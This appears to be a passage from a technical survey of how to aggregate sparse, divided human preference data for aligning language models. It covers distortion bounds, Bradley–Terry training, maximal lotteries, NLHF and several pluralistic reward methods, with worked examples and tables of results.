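The proof constructs a case in which one output is good but the comparison data can't distinguish it from the others. Let η = 4. Suppose 9.4% of raters value output A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90.6% value A at 0 and every other output at 0.05. A's supporters nearly always choose it and the other raters choose it 45% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons with each rival. The rivals also split evenly with one another, so every win rate is 50%, and the data would look the same if any other output were the good one.

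A method therefore can't do better than guess, and with many outputs it will almost always miss A. It then gets an average utility of 0.045 when 0.094 was available, a ratio of 2.07. With only four outputs, guessing picks A a quarter of the time, and the bound is about 1.64.

Asking each rater for more comparisons doesn't help if the method uses only the totals. Gölz and colleagues lower A's win rates very slightly below one half, so that A loses to every other output. The same lower bound then holds for any method, such as Borda, that selects A with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of outputs. To find A, a method would have to use the pattern within each rater's answers.

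D is the ratio of two rates at which the choice probability rises with the utility gap. The initial rate is η/4, and the average rate as the gap grows from 0 to 1 is σ(η) − ½. The same two rates imply that if one output wins at least half its comparisons with another, the second's average utility is at most D times the first's. The best output's average utility is therefore at most D times that of a Condorcet winner. When there is no Condorcet winner, a randomised rule called maximal lotteries attains the same bound.

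The table gives the formulas' values at several temperatures. For Borda, Gölz and colleagues prove only lower and upper bounds on the distortion.

| η | Chance of choosing an output worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lower bound for every method | Borda's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.07 | 2.68 to 4.30 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
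| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The second column shows what η means in practice. Gölz and colleagues suggest η = 4.6, which assumes that people pick the worst possible output over the best possible one 1% of the time. They consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. The 1% figure is a guess about raters, and it can't be checked with pooled single comparisons, because an even win rate is consistent with any η.

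Noisier raters make the problem easier. Raters make more mistakes when they care less about a choice, so their error rate indicates how much they care. If they never made mistakes, a comparison would show only which output a rater prefers. As η falls towards zero, D falls to 1, but win rates also approach one half, so the developer needs many more raters to measure them.

Distortion is also a ratio, so it depends on where zero lies. Suppose the 70% in the opening example valued X at 0.75 and Y at 1. They would make the same choices, and X would still be better by 0.125, but the ratio would fall from 1.71 to 1.18. In the proof's example, A's lead over its rivals is only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a distortion of 2 can describe a choice between two outputs that are both nearly worthless to most people.

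### Does RLHF do worse than it has to?

If fine-tuning isn't constrained to stay close to the original model, RLHF moves all its probability to the Borda winner and so has Borda's distortion. The upper bound on that distortion is D². The Borda winner may lose to the best output head to head, so the proof has to compare each of them with the average output, and each comparison multiplies the bound by D. The examples behind Borda's lower bound use very uneven sampling, with almost every comparison made against one output.

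Real fine-tuning does stay close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues treat this as a budget, a maximum KL divergence, and prove that it is equivalent to the usual penalty. They show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with η. A small version of their example has η = 4 and three outputs:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
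| 94% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.235 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Suppose nearly every comparison is against C. B wins 7.6% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 7.5%, so the reward model scores B above A. About 69% of raters would choose A over B, but almost none are asked to compare the two. This does no harm if the model can learn to produce C, which has the highest score. But if the original model almost never produces C, fine-tuning can't raise C's probability enough to matter within the budget. The choice is then between A and B, and RLHF picks B, even though A's average utility is four times B's. With η = 10 and the group sizes in the paper's proof, A's average utility is about 220 times B's.

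The example requires raters to judge outputs very unlike those the model produces. At η = 4, the published proof would give C a starting probability below 10⁻⁴⁷. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later proved that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, and let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio of an output's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the original model. In a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to ηB, up to logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, it grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate. A developer who collects comparisons of the model's own current outputs has close to no mismatch, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' outputs may have more.

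Gölz and colleagues have a further negative result, for data in which some pairs are much more common than others. They build a sequence of outputs in which each one beats the one before it, while average utility keeps falling. The population has three equal groups. At each step, the group that likes the current output most gets nothing from the next one, and the other two groups gain a little. With η = 4, the sequence begins like this:

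| Output | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.328 | 50.5% |
| 3 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.715 | 0.313 | 51.4% |
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.278 | 53.3% |

If raters almost always compare neighbours, the fitted scores rise along the chain and RLHF chooses the last output. That output's average utility approaches zero as the chain grows, so distortion has no upper limit at any η. But distortion grows slowly: at η = 4, the chain must have more than 300 outputs before the last is ten times worse than the first.

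A prompt with four or nine outputs can't reach that length, but a leaderboard more plausibly could. Gölz and colleagues find the result concerning for Arena, which oversamples new and highly ranked models. But the theorem covers only certain ways of choosing pairs, and they don't show that Arena uses one of them or that its users have the cyclical tastes the example also needs.

These bounds all consider one prompt at a time and the population of raters for which the method performs worst. They show that pooled comparisons can mislead and give the maximum extent, but they don't show how often real raters disagree in ways that cause this.

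### Indifference or an even split?

A developer might care about more than average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare an output that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first. With one comparison per rater, the developer can't tell which output that is, because an even win rate could mean either that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree.

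One comparison per rater can fail to reveal what raters disagree about, or whether they disagree at all. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features, and half the raters have the weights w while the other half have −w. For any pair of outputs, the two halves' probabilities of choosing the first output add up to 1, so its win rate is 50%. This is true for every w, including w = 0, where all the raters are indifferent.

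*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the further possibility that the question format hides indifference. If raters who see no difference between outputs have to pick one anyway, their arbitrary picks look the same as real preferences. Arena's "tie" button lets raters report that they have no preference, but many datasets have no such option.

### What do two comparisons per rater add?

Suppose half the raters in one population want long, formal answers and the other half want short, casual ones. In a second population, half want long, casual answers and half want short, formal ones. If the preferences are equally strong, every win rate is 50% in both populations, so one comparison per rater can't distinguish them. Two comparisons per rater can, if one pair of answers differs in length and the other in formality. Raters who choose the longer answer will also tend to choose the more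 formal one in the first population and the more casual one in the second.

The developer can tell the two populations apart only by linking each person's two answers, which requires recording which comparisons came from the same person. If the answers are pooled anonymously, both populations show 50% again.

Halpern and colleagues report a general result of this kind from *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026). Two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of rater types if utilities are linear in known features, raters always choose the output they value more, and some mild further conditions hold. Knowing this distribution, a developer could in principle optimise any measure of social welfare, including ones that protect the worst-off.

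If raters never make mistakes, multiplying all of one person's weights by ten changes none of their choices. The comparisons can therefore show what each type of rater cares about relative to its other concerns, but not whether one type cares more than another overall. Adding up utilities across people requires an assumption about that scale, such as that every type's weights have the same total size.

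A developer can work out a person's weights directly from enough of that person's comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this requires as many sufficiently different pairs as there are features, and the developer must also know the person's choice probability on each pair. A realistic reward model has thousands of features, so this would take far more comparisons than anyone would answer.

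### What does a choice among three add?

Chidambaram and colleagues' main positive result needs only one answer per rater, provided the rater chooses the best of three or more outputs. (Halpern and colleagues' survey describes it together with the two-comparison result, but it is about a single choice from a larger set.)

An example with a compromise option, M, shows why this works. Suppose half the raters value A, M and B at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1, again with η = 4. The middle column gives the win rate for every pair, and the other columns give the shares when raters choose the best of the three.

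| Population | A | M | B | Every pairwise win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Two opposed halves | 44% | 12% | 44% | 50% |

Few people choose the compromise when opinion is divided, because each half has something it likes better. Pairwise comparisons miss this completely.

The theorem itself comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012 for models of consumer choice. It identifies the full distribution of raters' weights under these conditions:

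- Utilities are linear in known features, and choices follow the many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model.
- The distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify.
- The features of the outputs vary freely in every direction around zero.
- Raters' weights are unrelated to the prompts and outputs they see.

The last condition does not hold for Arena and PRISM, where people write their own prompts. Someone who asks for legal advice probably wants different things from someone who asks for a poem. The third condition is hard to meet when all the outputs come from a single model, because they tend to resemble one another.

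The structure is essential because without it, the earlier result on ballot size still applies. When there are more than three outputs, even complete rankings of three don't determine how many people would put each output first. Linear utilities avoid this by tying people's opinions of the outputs they haven't seen to their opinions of the ones they have. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result from *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri et al., 2026), for a model where raters have hidden utilities for the outputs. Asking raters to pick the best of three outputs instead of the better of two makes that model almost completely identifiable, again under structural conditions.

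Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters. They used MPI, a set of 990 phrases, each counting for or against one of five personality traits. They invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated rater choose once, from either two or three phrases. Their method, EM-DPO, fits rater types by the same alternating process as the mixture models described earlier, but fine-tunes a separate language model for each type. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each personality. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

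| Training method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, best of two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but not with the third personality, for which a single model did slightly better. The paper's claim that three-way choices with EM-DPO performed best is therefore too strong. Even for the opposed pair, the method closed only about a third of the gap between guessing the raters' types and knowing them. A distribution that unlimited data would identify can still be hard to learn from the data available.

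*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about raters can improve the result, and that a method can learn the optimal policy if every user type gives feedback on each item. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, since how long a rater takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is.

### What if each rater judges the same pair several times?

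Aiyer and Shao drop the strong assumption of linear features and instead ask each rater to repeat the same comparison. In their setup, a context is one user with one task. The developer samples many contexts, picks two models for each, and collects d judgments of that pair. Utilities can differ in any way between users, tasks and models. The judgments within a context are independent draws from a Bradley–Terry model with a known parameter η. The goal is to rank the models by average utility. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models.

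Repeating the comparison once is enough to distinguish the populations in the opening example. If every rater compares X and Y twice, 71% give the same answer both times when there are two groups, compared with 50% when everyone slightly prefers Y. A result of 71% would show that opinion is divided, but not yet that X is better on average.

The simplest method estimates each context's utility gap from its d judgments, limits each estimate to the range of possible true gaps, −1 to 1, and averages the results. The limit biases the average. If a rater's true gap is 1, chance makes some estimates too low, but the limit prevents any from being too high, so the average falls below 1 by an amount of order 1/√d. Adding raters doesn't reduce this bias, because every rater with such a strong preference contributes the same error. Keeping the bias below Δ requires on the order of 1/Δ² judgments per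 context.

Aiyer and Shao's better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ). For a gap of 0.01, 1/Δ² is 10,000 and log(1/Δ) is 4.6, before any constant factors. One method removes the limit and replaces the usual log-odds estimate with

( H(W) − H(d − W) ) / η

where W is the number of times X won and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H(0) = 0. If p is the rater's chance of choosing X, the true utility gap is log( p/(1 − p) )/η, which equals an infinite series:

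(1/η) · Σ ( pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ ) / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The average value of the new estimate is exactly the first d terms of this series. The missing terms shrink exponentially with d, so a logarithmic number of repeats is enough. For the two-group population in the opening example, the series gives these averages:

| Judgments per rater | Estimated lead of X over Y |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.009 |
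| 2 | −0.013 |
| 4 | −0.006 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.120 |
| True value | 0.125 |

With fewer than five judgments of the pair per rater, the estimate puts the outputs in the wrong order, however many raters there are. The simple method happens to get this example right with four or more. Convergence to 0.125 is slow, which is easy to miss from the logarithm alone. At η = 4, each extra judgment from the most decided raters removes only about 2% of the remaining error, and the number of repeats needed grows roughly in proportion to e^η.

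The other improved estimator keeps the limited estimates but corrects them before averaging. With d judgments, only d + 1 estimates are possible. The method assigns each a new value, possibly outside the range from −1 to 1, so that the average is close to the truth for every possible utility gap. It also needs on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, but its guarantee requires more contexts.

Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on the logarithm. Even with unlimited raters, d independent answers from each reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. But average utility depends on the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which no finite combination of these powers matches exactly.

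Even so, the average number of judgments per rater can stay constant as Δ shrinks. A randomised method, named after Russian roulette, stops at a random point in the series and gives later terms extra weight when it reaches them. Most raters answer a few times, and a few answer many times. The maximum number of judgments from any one rater is still of order log(1/Δ).

Aiyer and Shao compare the four algorithms in synthetic experiments and in semi-synthetic ones based on Arena data, varying how much users disagree and which contexts appear. Arena's users rarely judge the same two answers twice, so such experiments have to simulate repeated votes. They can test how the algorithms perform if people behave as the model assumes, but they can't test that assumption.

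### Are repeated answers independent?

Repeating a comparison is a doubtful way to measure how strongly a rater prefers one answer, because the rater may remember their first choice and make it again whether or not they care much. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a rater's repeated answers can be perfectly correlated.

If every rater repeats their first answer, the extra judgments add no information. A rater who slightly preferred Y appears to prefer it overwhelmingly, and the estimate for the opening example has the wrong sign however many judgments each rater gives. X can also fall behind again when only some raters copy their first answer. 4% is enough at five judgments per rater, while at twenty it would take 69%.

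A developer could repeat comparisons days apart, swap the order of the outputs or use paraphrases, but a rater with a fixed rule, such as always choosing the answer without a factual error, would still make the same choice every time. The model would then estimate the strongest possible preference, even if the error hardly mattered to the rater.

The same difficulty arises if some raters are more careful than others. Suppose two people both value X above Y by 0.25, but one chooses with η = 4 and the other with η = 8. A method that assumes η = 4 for both will estimate that the second person cares twice as much. Repeated comparisons measure how consistently someone chooses, and they measure how much that person cares only if consistency and strength of preference are related in the same way for everyone.

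## Which aggregation methods have been proposed for sparse feedback from divided raters?

The standard pipeline resolves every disagreement between raters by fitting one score per output. Other methods can instead produce a mixture of outputs, several reward models or a different policy for each group of users. The methods also differ in the data they need, and some need more than a typical preference dataset contains.

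In the opening example with 23 raters, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Idealised Bradley–Terry training ranks C first.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The margin of one output over another is

M(y, z) = P(y over z) − P(z over y)

A maximal lottery picks an output at random, with probabilities chosen so that its expected margin against every output is at least zero. In a game where two players each pick an output without seeing the other's choice, and the first receives the margin of their output over the second's, the first player can use this lottery to avoid an expected loss. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. If the top outputs form a cycle instead, the lottery chooses at random among outputs in that cycle.

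Suppose ten raters judge each pair, with different raters for each. A wins 6 of 10 against B, B wins 7 of 10 against C, and C wins 8 of 10 against A. The margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. If a, b and c are the lottery's probabilities, it breaks even against each output when

- against A: −0.2b + 0.6c = 0
- against B: 0.2a − 0.4c = 0
- against C: −0.6a + 0.4b = 0

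So b = 3c and a = 2c, and the lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. In any three-way cycle, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Bradley–Terry training would give B and C the same score, because each wins 11 of its 20 comparisons.

These shares add up to 210%, but in a population of raters with consistent rankings they could add up to at most 200%, because each ranking can agree with at most two of the three wins. Small samples can still produce these shares. Halving every margin gives shares that such a population could have, without changing the lottery.

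With the 23 raters, the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with only 1/11, even though Bradley–Terry training ranks C first.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), introduced by Munos and colleagues, applies the game to whole language models. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the developer looks for the policy whose worst-case win rate against any other policy is highest. The payoffs come from a preference model, which predicts the share of raters who prefer one output to another. The language model trains against outputs from its own earlier versions. A KL penalty on each side for moving away from the original model makes the equilibrium unique.

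Maximal lotteries attain the best distortion that any method can guarantee with one comparison per rater, about 2.07 when η = 4. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF does too, for any KL budget and any way of sampling pairs. Its equilibrium policy wins, on average, at least half its comparisons with any policy the budget allows, including the one with the highest average utility. Because win rates are linked to utilities, this limits how much higher the best policy's average utility can be.

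The theorem assumes that every pair of outputs has some chance of appearing in the data. Its error term is small only when the number of comparisons on a prompt is well above 1/μ², where μ is the chance of drawing the output that raters see least. If that chance is one in a thousand, the developer needs about a million comparisons on that prompt.

A pair that nobody compared has no observed margin. In the example with ten raters per pair, suppose the record for C against A is missing. A's probability in the lottery could be anything from 25% to 67% if C's true margin over A is positive, and it is 100% if A beats C. The preference model has to estimate the missing margin from other pairs and prompts. Pásztor and colleagues describe two common sources of pairwise preferences: a model trained on the recorded comparisons, and a language model instructed to act as judge. The judge can cover every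 pair, but its margins come from its own judgments rather than the raters'. If the preference model is a Bradley–Terry model, its predictions contain no cycles, and without a penalty the lottery picks the output that the model scores highest.

Pásztor and colleagues change the game so that one player, the Leader, commits to an output, and the other, the Follower, sees it before responding. Without penalties, the Leader's best choice is the output with the highest support in its worst contest. This is the maximin rule, so the Leader doesn't need to randomize. In the 23-rater example, that output is B. In their experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Leader did about as well as an approximate Nash policy, and the Follower's revised outputs beat those from both RLHF and NLHF.

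Maximal lotteries don't change when someone adds an exact copy of an output, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near copy can change them, however close it is. Maximal lotteries also do little for minorities. If a prompt has two outputs and 51% of people prefer the first, the lottery always picks the first.

### Matching the population's first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the probability of each output to reflect the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data can't determine those shares, as the evenly split populations in an earlier section showed, but they do put an upper limit on each one. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each rival, so the share who rank A first can't exceed the lowest share who prefer A to any one rival. This bound, u(A), is A's maximin score divided by the number of raters.

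The method has two steps:

1. Compute u for every output.
2. Give each output a probability proportional to its u.

In the 23-rater example, the bounds are 8, 11 and 10 raters for A, B and C.

| Output | Raters who put it first | First places that fit the pairwise data | Population-proportional policy | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (35%) | 2 to 8 | 28% | 27% |
| B | 9 (39%) | 5 to 11 | 38% | 64% |
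| C | 6 (26%) | 4 to 10 | 34% | 9% |

With three outputs, every division of first places within the bounds fits the data, but with more than three, the bounds can include divisions that no population could produce.

This set of populations resembles the set of completions used for possible winners, since both contain everything that fits the data. But the two differ in how they treat people who weren't asked. In the running example with 17 raters for each pair, A won all its comparisons, yet some completions give D half of the first places. Kim and colleagues treat each observed share as the population's exact share. A then has a bound of 100% and every other output has a bound of zero, so the only population left is one where everybody likes A best. Treating the shares as exact is reasonable if the developer assigned pairs at random and has many raters for each. Seventeen is rather few,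 and the method makes no allowance for sampling error. It also ignores which comparisons came from the same rater, so it can keep populations that would be ruled out by considering each rater's answers together.

Kim and colleagues prove that the policy satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving an output up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one output to another, the policy favours it.
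- Population-proportional alignment: each output's probability is at least some positive fraction α of its share of first places. Here α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the bounds, or 23/29 in the example.
- Population-bounded manipulability: if a group with share w of the population misreports its preferences, its favourite gets a probability of at most (w + 1)/2. For a group of 30%, that is 65%.

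Choosing a random person's favourite would satisfy all four, with α = 1, but can't be done from pairwise data. With m outputs, no pairwise method can guarantee an α above 2/m for every population. No method can both guarantee proportional alignment and always choose the Condorcet winner. Developers can trade one against the other by multiplying each u by exp(s·u) before normalising. As s grows, the policy moves towards the maximin winner.

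One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, with 100,000 sampled comparisons. The win rate is against a film chosen at random.

| Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio of probability to first-place share |
|---|---|---|
| Population-proportional, s = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Population-proportional, large s | 77.8% | 0 |
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |

The zeros are partly a result of how the measure is defined, since any policy that never picks some group's favourite film scores zero. The bounds were also loose, averaging 0.19, while first-place shares for 20 films average 0.05. The average gain from misreporting was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and 0.09 under the new method with s = 1.

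The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. On ten questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated raters, the lowest ratio rose from zero under direct preference optimisation to 0.09, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On ordinary instructions with labels from GPT-4.1, the ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for preferences about style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for preferences about the level of expertise. No human judged these outputs, so the results are only early evidence that the method can run on a language model.

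The method relies on each output's worst pairwise result, which is hard to estimate from sparse data. If each pair has only one label, an output that loses even one comparison gets a bound of zero. A missing pair is less harmful because the minimum over the remaining pairs is still a valid, though looser, bound.

### Several reward models that disagree as raters do

A developer can also preserve disagreement among raters by training several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls such an ensemble calibrated if, for each pair of outputs, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer y to z, reward models with 70% of the weight should score y higher.

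Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known. An efficient method could also determine whether a real population could produce a given set of win rates, as the test above did for the 210% cycle, and that problem is hard in general. Approximate calibration needs few models. Drawing k raters at random and using their reward functions gives an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 models has a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

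Those individual reward functions are unknown, so the training procedure builds the ensemble in stages:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of raters who preferred each output.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predictions from the real shares.
3. Train another reward model on what is left, add it, and adjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error on held-out data stops falling.

The team trained up to eight Llama-3-8B reward models on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries with about 7.6 raters per pair, and PersonalLLM, which uses ten scoring models as raters. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward that predicts either 0% or 100% for each pair, and the gains levelled off at around six.

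That benchmark is easy to beat when raters are divided. Two reward models with opposite rankings would predict 50% for every pair, which is closer to the actual share than a prediction of 0% or 100% whenever the majority is below 75%. The average majority in MultiPref was 63%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would be a better baseline because it also predicts shares between 0% and 100%.

The method doesn't require rater identities. In principle it doesn't require several raters per pair either, because noise in the recorded shares adds the same expected error to every ensemble and so doesn't change which one is best. With only one label per pair, though, that noise is large, and the developer can't measure how well calibrated the ensemble is.

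Calibration on pairs also doesn't ensure calibration on choices among three or more outputs. As in the evenly split populations, an ensemble can match every pairwise win rate and still never choose an output that half the people like best. The paper acknowledges this limit and suggests collecting rankings or best-of-several choices.

After fine-tuning a policy on each reward model, a developer can show users several answers, combine the answers into one, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random for each request. The first two options require running every policy.

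### Combining rankings before training

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the voting rule explicit. In the simplest version, a jury replaces the single rater:

1. Each juror ranks the same set of outputs for a prompt.
2. A voting rule that the developer has chosen combines the rankings into one.
3. The reward model trains on the combined ranking as if it came from one person.

If the 23 raters were the jury, the Borda rule would return C, B, A, ranked pairs would return B, C, A, and instant runoff would return A, B, C. The combined ranking has one label per pair and no cycles, so idealised training reproduces it. Like majority labels, the combined ranking omits the size of each majority.

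The jury avoids missing comparisons by having every juror rank all the outputs, which costs 23 times as much as using a single rater. If jurors rank only some of the outputs, the developer must again choose among possible completions of their rankings.

The second version predicts the missing ratings with a model that learns to estimate how a person with given characteristics would rate an output. The developer then samples characteristics that represent the affected population, predicts a rating for each simulated person and combines the ratings into a reward. The developer could also skip reinforcement learning and train directly on the output that wins the simulated vote. The method depends on people's characteristics predicting their preferences, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* objects that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Conitzer and colleagues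 propose both versions but report no experiments.

### Changing the loss: the sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) keep a single reward model but change how it learns from disagreement. They want to estimate average utility, which pooled comparisons can't identify in general, so they assume that people's deviations from the average are symmetric. This means that for every type of rater who likes an output more than average, an equally common type likes it less than average by the same amount.

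If X and Y have the same average utility, then by symmetry X beats Y exactly 50% of the time. Raising X's average raises its win rate, so the majority always prefers the output with the higher average utility. The estimator therefore chooses scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible. It penalizes a large error in a score gap no more than a small one. When each output has its own free score, this is the Kemeny rule, which ranks the 23-rater example B, C, A.

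The symmetry has to hold for all outputs jointly, but the paper's general statement requires it only for each output separately. Suppose three equally common types deviate by −1, 0 and 1 on X and by 0, 1 and −1 on Y. Each output's deviations are symmetric and the averages are equal, but with η = 1, X wins only 47% of comparisons with Y. The condition is correct in the version for linear utilities.

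Aouad and colleagues show that standard training underweights raters with strong preferences, even in the symmetric case where feature differences follow a normal distribution. It estimates a weighted average of raters' preferences, where a rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p) and p is their chance of choosing a given output. Someone who chooses with 98% certainty on typical pairs gets about a twelfth of the weight of someone who chooses with 60%.

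But the sign estimator doesn't help when the disagreement is lopsided, as in the previous section's example, where 70% hold a weak preference and 30% hold a strong opposing one. With only two options, it follows the majority, just as standard training does. A majority cycle in the population would also show that the assumption is false.

For linear utilities, the method recovers the direction of the average preference vector, but not its length, from one comparison per rater and without rater identities. The error falls in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many. Minimising the number of contradictions exactly is NP-hard in general, so the method uses a smooth approximation that gets steeper during training.

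The team tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", each a language model prompted with one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The twins judged 43,834 pairs of answers, and the team fitted a utility function to each twin to represent its true preferences. Compared with standard training, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ordered wrongly from about 12% to 8%. It also beat a mixture model with two, three or five types of rater, even though the mixture model used information about which comparisons came from the same rater. The estimator did well even though its symmetry assumption didn't hold exactly, which is encouraging, but the twins may disagree less, or more regularly, than people do.

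### Different outputs for different groups

A developer who can tell which users want what can train separate policies instead of one compromise. One way to find the groups is clustering. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. They grouped the raters by the answers each had preferred and trained a small reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single pooled model to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The pooled model was a weak baseline, since it did worse than chance. Each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts, far more than most Arena users do.

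Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, need only one comparison per rater, but the developer must know which groups each person belongs to, both in training and in use. Groups can overlap. Training a separate policy for each combination would divide the data too finely, since six groups can form up to 64 combinations. Their algorithm, GLHF, shares each comparison among all of a rater's groups:

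1. Give every group a lottery over the prompt's outputs, and a weight.
2. When a rater arrives, take the weighted average of the lotteries for that rater's groups. Draw one output from it and another at random, and ask which is better.
3. In each of those groups' lotteries, shift probability towards the winner. Raise a group's weight if its lottery favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the average did.
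4. Deploy the average of the policies from all rounds.

With enough data, no fixed lottery has a noticeable advantage over this policy in any group. Each group's distortion is then at most 2.07 at η = 4, the same bound that NLHF guarantees for the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite output and the KL budget lets the policy choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the general bound.

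One test used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. The team turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison and measured distortion in six overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or people who work from home. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as 16 different personas. The table gives the average distortion in the worst-served group.

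| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that ignored groups served the worst-off group less well than random choice did. They raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

In these tests the simulated raters never made mistakes, a case in which the general bound is infinite. With η = 4 the results were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF on coffee. The finite-sample guarantee is also weak, because with about 3,000 raters a fixed lottery could still have a margin of 0.85 over the policy, out of a maximum of 1. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average.

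The algorithm learns about only one prompt with a fixed list of outputs, which is the larger obstacle to using it for language models. A preference dataset with a few raters on each of thousands of prompts would need a version that generalises across prompts, and neither the theory nor the tests cover that.

### The case for one pooled reward

Maximal lotteries, population-proportional policies, juries and calibrated ensembles are unnecessary when all raters hold the same ranking, because they then favour the same output as Bradley–Terry training. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pooled rewards have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

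A pooled reward is also the easiest to train on sparse data. It can be trained with one comparison per rater and no identities or group labels, and data from one prompt helps with others. Splitting the data can hurt performance. With the digital twins, the mixture model improved on standard training when there were two types of rater but got worse with three or five. In the film test, pooled training had the highest win rate among the standard methods. Even for the twins, it ordered about 88% of pairs correctly.

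So a developer has good reason to start with a pooled reward for questions of accuracy or clarity, and to look for another method where raters' values or tastes divide them. But a developer can't tell which prompts divide raters from one comparison per prompt, so some prompts need several raters even if the final method needs only one for each.

| Method | Comparisons needed | Information about raters | Result | Tests described here |
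|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | One per rater; pairs may be missing | None | One score per output | Baseline in most of the tests |
| NLHF | Win rates for every pair, or a model that predicts them | None | A mixture that no other policy beats | Film rankings, coffee ratings, AI ratings |
| Population-proportional learning | Accurate win rates, especially in each output's worst contest | None | Probabilities close to first-place shares | Film rankings, simulated and AI labels |
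| Calibrated ensemble | Several raters per pair, at least for checking | None | Several reward models | Three human datasets, one with AI scores |
| Jury | A full ranking from every juror | A representative jury | One combined ranking per prompt | None |
| Modelled raters | Enough to predict ratings from characteristics | Characteristics of raters and of the population | One score from simulated ratings | None |
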